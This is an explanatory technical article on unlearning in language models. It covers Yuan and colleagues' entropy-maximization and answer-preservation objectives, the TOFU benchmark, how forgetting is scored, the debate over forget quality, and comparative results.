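# Entropy maximization and answer preservation for unlearning in language models

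## What unlearning asks of a language model and what the model should say afterwards

Machine unlearning removes chosen content from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers first developed it for classifiers, which sort inputs into labelled categories, and later applied it to large language models, which can memorize parts of their training text and repeat them when prompted. Most methods briefly continue the model's training with a modified objective so that it stops producing the unwanted content but otherwise behaves as before.

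Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) proposed two such objectives in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. ME+GD trains the model to guess at random on the content it should forget. IDK+AP trains it to reply that it does not know, while protecting its answers to other questions. Much of the paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, concerns how a model should respond after the content is removed.

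### Why anyone unlearns

Privacy law is the most common motive for unlearning. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the deletion of their personal data, for instance after they withdraw consent. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in the survey *SoK*, count this right among the main legal reasons for work on unlearning, and the European Data Protection Board's report *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) describes it as one of the most frequently exercised rights. Copyright is another motive, and the New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, add a safety motive, since a model that troubleshoots laboratory work could help somebody build a biological weapon.

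Deleting the offending documents and retraining the model would settle all of these cases, but it is too expensive to repeat for each request. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article. Forgetting that person involves very little data, while the model cost millions of dollars in data and computation. *TOFU* therefore considers only methods whose computation grows in proportion to the amount of data the model should forget.

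### Two sets of examples, two losses

An unlearning run needs a forget set, the examples whose content the model should no longer reveal, and a retain set, the examples it should still answer well. In the textbook definition, the retain set is all the remaining training data. Developers often cannot obtain all of that data because of storage, privacy or access constraints, as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) points out, so they use an approximation. Yuan and colleagues use "retain set" to mean examples that resemble the forget set but are not in it, and they test general knowledge separately.

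*LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for unlearning methods, requires a successful method to move the model's output on forget-set prompts well away from the unwanted reply, including on paraphrases not used in training. The method should also leave replies on the retain set mostly unchanged and take less compute than retraining.

These demands pull against each other. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything has forgotten very well in one sense, as Zhang and colleagues observe, and it is useless. Most methods therefore add two losses, a loss being a number that training drives down:

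$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

The first term acts on the forget set and the second on the retain set. The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of protection relative to forgetting. To limit computation, Maini and colleagues draw one random retain example for every forget example.

The plainest forget loss is gradient ascent (GA), which runs ordinary training backwards. Write $p(y|x)$ for the probability the model gives to answer $y$ after question $x$. Normal training raises this probability. GA lowers it on the forget set by minimizing

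$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log p(y|x)\right].$$

The loss can fall forever because a logarithm has no lower bound. Zhang and colleagues showed on a simple classifier that the gradient stays roughly constant in size even after the model has stopped predicting the answer, and each further step pushes the weights farther from where they started. In their language-model tests, usefulness soon dropped to zero and the output turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

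Their remedy is negative preference optimization (NPO). It adapts a method that trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and keeps only the rejected half, which here means the true answers in the forget set:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{p(y|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive hyperparameter. The gradient of the NPO loss is the GA gradient multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. This factor equals 1 at the start, when the two models agree, and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable, which weakens NPO's updates. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the factor approaches 1 and NPO reduces to GA.

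Two other baselines train the model to give a specified response. "I don't know" fine-tuning (IDK), which Maini and colleagues introduced with TOFU, pairs each forget-set question with one of 100 rejection templates, such as "I'm not sure", and trains the model on these pairs in the ordinary way. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both halves of the preference pair, with the rejection template as the preferred answer and the true answer as the rejected one. Maini and colleagues also tried DPO and found it unstable.

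The usual retain losses are gradient descent (GD), which is further training on the correct answers, and a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The KL penalty keeps the model's word-by-word predictions close to those it made before unlearning, whether or not they were right. Yuan and colleagues compare their methods with seven pairings: GA, NPO and DPO with each of the two retain losses, and IDK with GD. A model can still collapse when a retain loss is used. After two epochs (passes through the forget set) of GA with KL, one of Maini and colleagues' models answered a question about a novelist's plans with a sentence that ended in "running running running".

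### Untargeted or targeted

A practitioner has to decide early whether to specify the new answer. GA and NPO make the old answer less likely without specifying a replacement, which Yuan and colleagues call untargeted unlearning. IDK and DPO are targeted methods that train the model to give a specified reply, usually a refusal.

Samples from Yuan and colleagues show the difference. In one, the model was asked for book titles by Takashi Nakamura, an author invented for the TOFU benchmark. After unlearning with NPO and GD, it produced a fluent paragraph about romance, drama and suspense that still contained a correct title, *The Breath Between Waves*. After unlearning with IDK and GD, it replied that it was not well-versed in the subject.

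Yuan and colleagues consider the targeted kind friendlier to users, which is hard to dispute for a chatbot. A known side effect is that the model easily starts refusing questions in the retain set too, because they look much like those in the forget set. A refusal also may not show that the knowledge is gone. Ren and colleagues sort methods by intention into removal, which tries to eliminate the knowledge, and suppression, which only controls the output and may leave the knowledge in the model. They class refusal training as suppression, and GA and NPO as removal. They note that data-protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge. But they also review findings that many methods meant to remove knowledge behave like suppression in practice.

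### Imitating a model that never saw the data

Untargeted unlearning may not specify the model's reply, but researchers have long treated the reply of a model retrained without the forget set as the ideal. Yuan and colleagues reject that ideal for language models, first because nobody can say what such a model would do. A researcher can retrain a small image classifier and compare, but most people lack the compute to retrain a language model. Most also couldn't clean the data, which would require finding every passage related to the person in question in an enormous corpus. In addition, a language model produces free text, which can vary far more than a choice among labels.

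To build TOFU, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, using attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. Because the authors do not exist, no model has read about them before. Fine-tuning a base model on all 200 produces the model that must unlearn. Fine-tuning the same base model on the retain set alone takes little compute and produces a substitute for the ideal retrained model.

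Yuan and colleagues tested this substitute on questions about authors absent from its training data. One question asks for the occupations of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents. In the dataset, her father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed. The substitute answered that her father was a renowned makeup artist and her mother a research scientist. Using GPT-4o as the judge, they found that the substitute hallucinated in this way on 74% of the forget-set questions. GPT-4o was told to count a reply as a hallucination only if it answered the question directly and contradicted the reference answer, so admissions of ignorance did not count.

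They also report an average overlap of 0.4082 between the stand-in's replies and the true answers on ROUGE, a word-matching score that runs from 0 to 1, and call it significant. This is weaker evidence than the 74%, because Maini and colleagues found that a Llama-2-7B that had never seen any TOFU data already scored 0.3640 on samples from the dataset, against 0.9849 after fine-tuning on it. Most of the overlap probably comes from shared phrasing, since almost any reply about Hsiao's parents will repeat her name and the word "father". The hallucination rate may also be higher than it would be for a model retrained in full, because the stand-in had just been trained on data in which every question received a confident, specific answer.

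The practical worry remains despite both points. If a model makes false statements about someone who asked for erasure, that person cannot tell whether the unlearning caused them or the model makes things up anyway. Other people may believe and spread the false statements, and the person may have to publish the true facts to correct them, which defeats the purpose of the request. Yuan and colleagues conclude that an unlearned model should either produce nothing relevant or openly show ignorance.

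This conflicts with the traditional definition of forgetting. Zhang and colleagues want the model to behave as if it had never trained on the forget set, and Maini and colleagues call indistinguishability from a model trained only on the retain set the ultimate goal. Ren and colleagues write the task as a minimization problem: among all the output distributions a method can reach, find the one closest to the retrained model's. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) still adopted this ideal. So did *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, although it also took up Yuan and colleagues' split between targeted and untargeted methods. By this standard, the makeup artist is not a failure, because a language model that knows nothing of Hsiao Yun-Hwa will invent something.

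The standard also helps auditors in a way that refusals cannot. Maini and colleagues ask how anyone can tell, if a model always declines to discuss a person, whether the information is still in the model and can be extracted. An auditor who wants to know whether the data still influence the model has good reason to compare it with a model never trained on them. But a company facing a complaint from a real person named Hsiao Yun-Hwa has more use for a model that does not make up her parents' jobs.

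Another difficulty with using a retrained model as the ideal is that the result of unlearning can depend on the order of the original training. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in four different orders, then used the same procedure to unlearn one dataset. The loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by more than 20% with the order of training. For a simplified linear model, they proved that gradient ascent makes models trained in different orders diverge exponentially fast, so they cannot both end up near the same retrained model. Their result covers methods that use only the forget set, such as GA and NPO alone, but not ME+GD or IDK+AP, which also use a retain set.

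Those two recipes match the two halves of Yuan and colleagues' conclusion. For untargeted unlearning, they pair maximizing entropy (ME), a forget loss, with GD. For targeted unlearning, they pair answer preservation (AP), a retain loss, with IDK. They also tried ME with KL and DPO with AP, but never trained ME and AP together. There would be little reason to, because AP guards against refusals on the retain set, and ME does not teach the model to refuse.

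### The three test settings

*TOFU.* The first tests use the unmodified TOFU benchmark, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. Its three tasks, forget01, forget05 and forget10, remove 2, 10 and 20 of the 200 authors. Questions about real authors and world facts test whether unlearning damages other knowledge. Yuan and colleagues start from a Llama2-chat-7B already fine-tuned on all 200 authors and unlearn for 5 epochs with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 32. TOFU is convenient because the model learns about the authors in a brief fine-tuning, but this is also its main limit, since a real person's data usually enter during the far longer pretraining.

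*Continual unlearning.* In practice, unlearning requests arrive one after another. Yuan and colleagues knew of no benchmark for this, so they extended TOFU. The model receives 10 successive requests to forget 1% of the data each, 10 requests of 5% each, or 9 requests of 10% each. The data it has not yet been asked to forget serves as the retain set, which shrinks with each request. The last series stops at nine requests, with 20 authors left in the dataset, so that some data remains for training and testing.

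*Real people.* In the third setting, the knowledge to be forgotten comes from the model's original training. *Learning to Refuse* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) collected 20 question-answer pairs for each of 2,492 people with Wikipedia pages and found 466 people about whom Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered at least 80% of the questions correctly. Yuan and colleagues chose 20 people for the model to forget and 40 others as neighbours. They used 20 of the neighbours for the retain loss and kept the other 20 to test whether protection extends to people not included in the unlearning data. Because the original training text is unknown, the forget set consists of the model's own replies. For a question about the nationality of the film director Dario Argento, for example, the model trains on its own two-sentence biography of him, but the scoring uses the short reference answer that he is Italian.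 Five standard benchmarks, covering arithmetic, reasoning and general knowledge among other things, measure damage to the model's other abilities.

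## How to measure whether a model has forgotten

Yuan and colleagues apply the same six scores to the model's answers in all three settings. Most earlier work relied on ROUGE alone. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and after unlearning a model should score high on the retain set and low on the forget set. On TOFU, they compute the scores on up to 300 question-answer pairs from each set.

### Three inherited scores

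Three of the six metrics come from TOFU. The version of ROUGE used here is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the reply and the true answer, divided by the length of the true answer.

Probability measures how likely the model is to produce the true answer, adjusted for length, regardless of its actual reply. Maini and colleagues use the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words). Yuan and colleagues cite this definition but print the formula for an ordinary average, which falls less when one token is very unlikely. If four tokens have probabilities of 1, 1, 1 and 0.0001, the geometric mean is 0.1 and the ordinary average is 0.75.

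The truth ratio compares wrong answers with a right one:

$$\text{TR} = \frac{\text{average } P(\text{wrong answers})}{P(\text{paraphrased true answer})}.$$

One TOFU question asks which genre the fictional author Carmen Montenegro writes in. The paraphrased correct answer is that her primary literary genre is historical fiction, and a wrong answer has the same wording but ends in "Romance". Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact training sentence. The truth ratio (TR) divides the probability of the wrong answer by that of the paraphrase, and it should be near 1 for a model that knows nothing about Montenegro. The reported score is $\max(0, 1-\text{TR})$ on the retain set and $1-\min(\text{TR}, 1/\text{TR})$ on the forget set. The forget-set score is zero only when TR is exactly 1, so a model that assigns higher probability to the wrong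 answers also counts as not having forgotten.

### Three added scores

*Token entropy (TE)* detects repetition. Asked where to find the Eiffel Tower, a model unlearned with GA and GD replied that it is in Paris, France, and then wrote "work" over and over. Its ROUGE was a perfect 1, because the true answer is just "Paris". For a reply of $n$ tokens, of which $m$ are distinct, let $q_j$ be the share of the reply taken up by the $j$-th distinct token. Then

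$$\text{TE} = \frac{q_1\log_2(1/q_1) + \dots + q_m\log_2(1/q_m)}{\log_2 n}.$$

A reply of eight identical tokens scores 0. A reply of four different tokens, each used twice, scores 2/3, because the numerator is $\log_2 4 = 2$ and the denominator is $\log_2 8 = 3$. A reply of eight different tokens scores 1. A high score only rules out repetition, since a short refusal also scores close to 1.

*Cosine similarity (CS)* detects replies that have drifted in meaning, usually through padding. Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors, encodes the replies given before and after unlearning. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, with negative values set to 0. One retain-set question asks how many novels Yevgeny Grimkov has published. The true answer is nine, but a model unlearned with NPO and GD said five and added a list of titles, some of them twice. ROUGE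 barely drops, because seven of the eight words in the true answer appear in the reply in the right order. Cosine similarity drops because of the added list. But it compares the reply with the model's own earlier reply, not with the true answer, so a reply that repeats an earlier mistake still scores well.

*The entailment score (ES)* detects wrong facts. When asked to name an author born in Kuwait City on a given date, one model repeated most of the question in its answer but gave the name "Fatima Al-Sabah" instead of "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti". Yuan and colleagues catch such errors with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The entailment score is the share of question-answer pairs labelled "entailment".

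On TOFU, the direction of the test differs between the retain set and the forget set. On the retain set, the test is whether the reply follows from the true answer. A reply that correctly says Grimkov wrote nine novels but invents their titles fails, because the titles do not follow from the true answer. On the forget set, the test is whether the true answer follows from the reply. The invented titles make no difference there, because the reply still reveals the true answer.

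An entailment test in either direction can miss a bad reply. On the retain set, a vague reply follows easily from the true answer, which may be why the model unlearned with NPO and KL on forget10 has an entailment score of 0.72 but a ROUGE of only 0.32. On the forget set, strict entailment requires the reply to contain the whole true answer, so a reply that leaks one of the four book titles in the reference answer about Takashi Nakamura could still be scored as forgotten.

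For real people, Yuan and colleagues test on both sets whether the true answer follows from the reply. The reference answers are too short for the reverse test. For example, a biography doesn't follow from "Dario Argento is Italian." They also found that the NLI model handled strings of meaningless characters badly, so they label any pair with a ROUGE below 0.1 as "not entailment". This rule probably determines the label for most of ME+GD's replies on the forget set, which are strings of that kind.

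### Model utility and forget efficacy

Two summary numbers combine the scores. Model utility (MU) is the harmonic mean of all six scores on the content the model should keep:

$$\text{MU} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/s_i}.$$

On TOFU, $n$ is 18, because Yuan and colleagues compute the six scores on the retain set, on questions about real authors and on world facts. Forget efficacy (FE) is one minus the ordinary average of five scores on the forget set, without token entropy:

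$$\text{FE} = 1 - \frac{\text{ROUGE} + P + \text{TR} + \text{CS} + \text{ES}}{5}.$$

The forget10 results for DPO+GD and ME+GD show how differently the two averages behave.

| Score | DPO+GD, retain set | DPO+GD, forget set | ME+GD, retain set | ME+GD, forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.0088 | 0.0050 | 0.8574 | 0.0392 |
| Probability | 0.6149 | 0.5442 | 0.9479 | 0.0098 |
| Truth ratio (rescaled) | 0.3750 | 0.3470 | 0.4511 | 0.1122 |
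| Token entropy | 0.9999 | not used | 0.9684 | not used |
| Cosine similarity | 0.0930 | 0.0833 | 0.9412 | 0.0908 |
| Entailment score | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.7833 | 0.0033 |

DPO+GD refuses nearly every retain-set question, so its entailment score there is 0. MU is the harmonic mean of six retain-set scores, which is 0 if any of them is 0. The model's MU is therefore 0, although it still gives the correct retain-set answers a probability of about 0.61. An ordinary average of the six scores would be 0.35, but the lower score is more appropriate for a chatbot that answers almost no retain-set questions.

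For ME+GD, the five forget-set scores average 0.0511, which gives an FE of 0.9489. DPO+GD reaches 0.8041 even though the true answer still has a probability of 0.54, because three scores near zero offset it in the ordinary average. Llama-3 scores 0.30 on the real-person questions before any unlearning, so FE is also not the percentage of content forgotten.

FE does not penalize gibberish. Yuan and colleagues deliberately leave out token entropy because untargeted unlearning may produce random output and token entropy does not compare the output with a true answer. One of ME+GD's replies to the question about Nakamura's books was a single Cyrillic letter repeated to the end, which is close to ideal on FE. Checking that replies on the forget set are readable requires another score. The benchmarking software in *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) includes one that uses a classifier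 trained to recognize gibberish, and counts the result towards utility.

### The dispute over forget quality

TOFU's older measure of forgetting, called forget quality, requires a second model trained only on the retain set. The tester computes the truth ratio for every forget-set question on both models, then uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to find the largest gap $D$ between the two cumulative distributions. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Researchers usually treat a value above 0.05 as success, because the difference between the models is then not statistically significant.

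Forget quality depends heavily on the number of questions. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) approximates it as $2\exp(-nD^2)$, where $n$ is the number of questions in the forget set and $D$ is the gap. A gap of 0.2 gives a forget quality of about 0.40 on the 40 questions of forget01, but about $2\times10^{-7}$ on the 400 questions of forget10. Passing on forget01, the smallest task, is therefore weak evidence that a model has forgotten.

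Yuan and colleagues object that forget quality can change by many orders of magnitude while the output hardly changes. They followed ME+GD through five epochs on forget10. After the first epoch, the model still gave the true answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents, and forget quality was $2.0\times10^{-13}$. After the second, the reply was an unreadable string and forget quality had risen to 0.29. After the fifth, the reply was just as unreadable, but forget quality had fallen to $2.4\times10^{-17}$. They attribute the rise and fall to the probabilities on the forget set dropping to the retrained model's level and then continuing below it.

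They also found high forget quality alongside leaks. NPO+GD on forget01 reached a forget quality of 0.92 at its ninth epoch, when 11 of its 40 replies (27.5%) still entailed the true answer. Its ROUGE score of 0.42 is little evidence of a leak, because the retrained stand-in averaged 0.41. The 11 replies are better evidence, but a fair comparison would also need the stand-in's entailment score, since some of TOFU's answers may be easy to guess.

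One defense of forget quality is that it measures closeness to a retrained model rather than silence or ignorance. By that standard the final score of $2.4\times10^{-17}$ is correct, because no retrained model answers in random characters, and the 0.29 is the score that is hard to defend. *Nullify* (2026), which steers a model's internal activations instead of retraining it, still defends forget quality this way and reports 0.96 on forget05. Yet its model abstains on forget-set questions, whereas Yuan and colleagues' stand-in for a retrained model mostly made up answers. Evidently, two models can have matching truth ratios and still respond to questions very differently.

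Some researchers who share the goal also reject the measure. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to unlearn 1% of TOFU from a Llama-3.1-8B. Forget quality rose from about $10^{-21}$ to about $10^{-5}$, while the model still recited answers it was meant to forget word for word. The model still clearly failed the test at $10^{-5}$, but anyone using the score to track progress would have seen a large improvement where there was none. The score also changed drastically when they replaced the paraphrased answers with the original ones.

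Their alternative, FADE, draws 100 answers per question from each model and measures how probable they are under the other model. On this measure, many methods left the model farther from the retrained one than it was before unlearning. But FADE still needs a retrained model. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test but applies it to the model's confidence in the most important tokens, after correcting for bias with a validation set.

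### Which scores can be trusted

The most direct check of the entailment score comes from Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, a paper first released in 2025 and revised in 2026 for a conference in February 2027. They scored Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 12 unlearned versions of it with a base-size NLI model, a larger NLI model and GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The three agreed closely:

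| Model | Base NLI | Large NLI | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| ELM | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| RMU | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| IDK+AP | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| NPO | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

ELM trains the model to respond like a novice in the dangerous subject, and RMU scrambles its internal representations of the forget set. The comparison supports using the entailment score to rank methods, but as Fan and colleagues say, the score can still contain errors even when judges agree. They used WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and tested only whether the true answer follows from the reply, so the retain-set direction on TOFU remains unchecked. A low score also doesn't prove that the model forgot selectively. In one of their examples, the NPO model answered a question about viruses by repeating "@nate" several times.

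Two larger comparisons that include the inherited scores both favour extraction strength, a measure that Yuan and colleagues did not use. Extraction strength is the share of the true answer that the model can complete by itself. The tester supplies the question and the first $k$ tokens of the answer, and finds the smallest $k$ for which the model produces the rest exactly. If a ten-token answer needs three tokens of help, its extraction strength is 0.7. Papers often abbreviate this measure to ES, which is also the abbreviation for the entailment score.

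*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested whether unlearning scores remain reliable when somebody attacks the model. The attacks were jailbreak prompts, decoding of the model's middle layers, brief retraining on the forgotten data and random changes to the tokens. A good score's values before and after each attack should correlate strongly, so that the ranking of methods stays the same. Extraction strength was the most robust score overall, and ROUGE was the least robust under every attack except the decoding of middle layers. The paper left out scores that need a retrained model or use GPT as a judge.

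To test scores that measure forgetting, Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on the forget10 facts in various formats and 30 without them. A score's faithfulness is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen model with the knowledge above one without it, so random ranking would give 0.5. The researchers then tested the scores' robustness on roughly 400 unlearned models, by retraining the models on the forget set and by compressing their weights to 4-bit precision.

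| Score | Faithfulness | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

They used a modified truth ratio that measures knowledge directly, so the 0.95 does not fully apply to the version in FE. Their 12 candidates also did not include any of the three scores that Yuan and colleagues added.

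*Learning What to Forget* (2026) points out that one mismatch late in the answer distorts extraction strength. If the model gets only the ninth of ten tokens wrong, the tester must supply the first nine, and the score falls to 0.1 even though the model can produce nearly all of the answer.

There is strong evidence against relying on ROUGE alone. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) compared ROUGE with human judgments on 360 queries and found poor agreement, while Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge agreed with people almost perfectly. They also asked each forget-set question in 15 paraphrases, with and without other questions placed in front, and counted a fact as forgotten only if every attempt failed. This raised the measured forget-set accuracy of unlearned models by up to 43%. FE uses only one wording per question, so a model with a high FE might still reveal the answer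 when the question is reworded.

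## Maximizing entropy so that the model guesses at random

Yuan and colleagues' maximizing-entropy (ME) loss trains the model to predict on the forget set as a model with random weights would, giving every token in the vocabulary about the same chance of coming next. They chose this target because nobody can say what a retrained language model would answer. A model with random weights has predictions that are easy to specify, and it cannot leak data because it has seen none.

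### The loss

Join a question and its answer into one sequence of $T$ tokens. Let $P_t$ be the model's predicted distribution for token $t$, and let $U$ be the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $K$ tokens in the vocabulary a probability of $1/K$. The loss is the average distance between the two:

$$L_{\text{ME}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{KL}(P_t\,\|\,U)\right].$$

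For a single token, the definition of the KL divergence gives

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,U) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} P(j)\log\frac{P(j)}{1/K} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} P(j)\log P(j) + \log K = \log K - H(P).$$

Here $H(P)$ is the entropy of the prediction, a measure of the model's uncertainty. Since $\log K$ is constant, minimizing the loss maximizes the entropy. $H(P)$ differs from token entropy, which measures repetition in a finished reply.

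With a vocabulary of four words and natural logarithms, $\log K$ is 1.39:

| Prediction | Entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 1.33 | 0.05 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.39 | 0 |

The second prediction's loss is about 96% lower than the original, yet the first word is still the most likely. If that word is the secret, a model that always outputs its most likely word will still reveal it. A low ME loss therefore doesn't prove that the model has forgotten, and testers have to check its replies.

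The ME loss can never fall below zero, whereas the gradient ascent (GA) loss has no lower bound. The difference shows in their gradients with respect to the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. For GA, the gradient on the true token's logit is $1-p$, where $p$ is that token's probability, so it is largest when the token is already improbable. For ME, the gradient on token $j$'s logit is $P(j)\,(\log P(j) + H(P))$, which is zero when the distribution is flat. Because the updates shrink to zero as the model reaches this goal, Yuan and colleagues expect ME to avoid catastrophic collapse. Earlier updates can still damage other knowledge, however, so the retain loss has to protect it.

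### Settings

The full objective is

$$L_{\text{ME+GD}} = \alpha L_{\text{ME}} + L_{\text{GD}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of forgetting. Yuan and colleagues used 0.1 for the ordinary TOFU tasks and 0.5 for real people. For continual unlearning they chose 1.0, because some requests may be harder to carry out than others. When they varied $\alpha$ on TOFU, forget efficacy (FE) was poor at very small values, rose with $\alpha$ and levelled off at about 0.1. Model utility (MU) hardly responded, except that a very large $\alpha$ lowered it slightly on forget01.

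Most earlier methods compute the forget loss on the answer alone. ME also computes it on the question, so the model learns to be uncertain from the start of the sequence. When Yuan and colleagues left out the question tokens, performance on the retain set became less stable during training.

The evidence for GD over KL as the retain loss is less consistent. In the original tests, ME+KL forgot slightly more than ME+GD but lost much more utility. On forget10, ME+KL had an MU of 0.64 and an FE of 0.97, against 0.74 and 0.95 for ME+GD, and on forget01 its MU was only 0.51. Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, reran both and found almost no difference, with an MU on forget10 of 0.738 for ME+KL and 0.734 for ME+GD. This may be because the two papers define the KL penalty in opposite directions. Yuan and colleagues measure the divergence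 of the new model from the old one, while Zare Zade and colleagues measure that of the old model from the new. Anyone who prefers KL may want to check which version their software uses.

### Results on TOFU

After five epochs, ME+GD had the highest MU among the untargeted methods on all three tasks, and also the highest FE:

| Method | forget01 MU | forget01 FE | forget05 MU | forget05 FE | forget10 MU | forget10 FE |
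|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA+GD | 0.670 | 0.591 | 0.000 | 0.877 | 0.559 | 0.935 |
| GA+KL | 0.648 | 0.603 | 0.000 | 0.930 | 0.000 | 0.902 |
| NPO+GD | 0.641 | 0.611 | 0.547 | 0.692 | 0.565 | 0.767 |
| NPO+KL | 0.629 | 0.607 | 0.523 | 0.709 | 0.441 | 0.768 |
| ME+GD | 0.727 | 0.920 | 0.747 | 0.931 | 0.736 | 0.949 |

Zare Zade and colleagues measured an MU of about 0.76 before unlearning, so ME+GD reduces utility only slightly here. When given a retain-set question about the name of a romance author from Kingston, Jamaica, the ME+GD model correctly answered Jordan Sinclair, while the NPO+GD model answered that Kingston has no renowned romance authors.

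Yuan and colleagues also extended training to ten epochs. NPO's forgetting stalled as its gradient shrank. GA+GD regained some utility on forget05 but stayed well below ME+GD, whose utility held steady even after its FE stopped rising. ME+GD also worked with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. With LoRA, MU on the three tasks was between 0.74 and 0.75, though FE on forget10 fell to 0.886.

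### Repeated requests

ME+GD kept its utility through all three series of successive requests, including the one that removed 90% of the authors. In the series of ten 1% requests, the MU of every baseline except IDK+GD fell to nearly zero at some point.

NPO's failure is odd because it had handled forget10, which removes as much data in a single request. Yuan and colleagues trace the failure to the reference model. NPO weakens its updates when the true answer is less probable than it was under the reference. In a series of requests, the reference for each request is the model left by the previous one. The ratio of the two probabilities therefore resets to 1, and NPO begins each request at full strength, even if earlier requests have already made the new forget set's answers improbable.

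To test this explanation, the researchers kept the original model as the reference throughout. NPO's utility then stabilized, but it remained below that of ME+GD and IDK+AP. This fix also requires the company to store a model that still contains everything people have asked it to erase. ME avoids this problem because it needs no reference model.

Zare Zade and colleagues repeated the three series and likewise found ME stable. On the 10% requests, ME's average of MU and FE stayed at roughly 70 out of 100 under their stricter definition of FE, while the average for their own method stayed close to 75.

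### Results on real people

Forgetting 20 real people damaged the model more. ME+GD raised FE from 0.304 to 0.931, but MU fell from 0.615 to 0.490. On questions about unseen neighbours, whom the model was not meant to forget, the share of replies that entailed the true answer fell from 63% to 49%, a drop of more than a fifth.

Much of this damage may come from the retain training. In a LoRA version of the experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained a control with GD on the neighbours and no forget loss. Its MU was 0.482, against 0.458 for ME+GD. Training on 20 neighbours was apparently enough to disturb the model's answers about the other 20, and the forget loss added only a little more damage.

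The other untargeted methods did far worse, and none had an MU above 0.25. Their scores on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, fell from 0.511 to between 0 and 0.074, while ME+GD still scored 0.485. Yuan and colleagues suspect that TriviaQA scores drop the most because its short questions and answers look like those in the forget set. ME+GD's average over the five general benchmarks fell from 0.566 to 0.529, with most of the loss in school mathematics and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

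### The objection to gibberish

Zare Zade and colleagues object that answering forgotten questions with gibberish makes the unlearning obvious and may still let someone extract the content. The first problem is serious for privacy, because anyone could ask the model about a list of names, note which ones produce gibberish, and so identify people who had probably asked for erasure. A refusal reveals less, because a model may also refuse when it has never heard of someone.

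Their alternative, attention smoothing, is meant to produce fluent replies without the facts. Attention determines how much weight a language model gives each earlier token. Zare Zade and colleagues copy the model and spread the copy's attention more evenly by dividing its attention scores by a temperature, set to 2.3 on TOFU. In their measurements, this made factual words much less probable but affected grammatical words such as "is" and "the" far less. They then train the original model to imitate the copy on the forget set, with GD or KL on the retain set.

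They also redefined FE. Their version drops cosine similarity, adds token entropy, and takes the harmonic mean, as MU does. On forget10, ME+GD scores 45.95 out of 100 and attention smoothing with GD scores 78.72. The components, arranged so that higher is better, show where the difference comes from:

| Component on forget10 | ME+GD | Attention smoothing + GD |
|---|---|---|
| 100 − ROUGE | 96.29 | 64.75 |
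| 100 − probability | 99.07 | 86.53 |
| 100 − truth-ratio score | 90.01 | 79.01 |
| 100 − entailment score | 99.33 | 91.67 |
| Token entropy | 14.89 | 79.34 |

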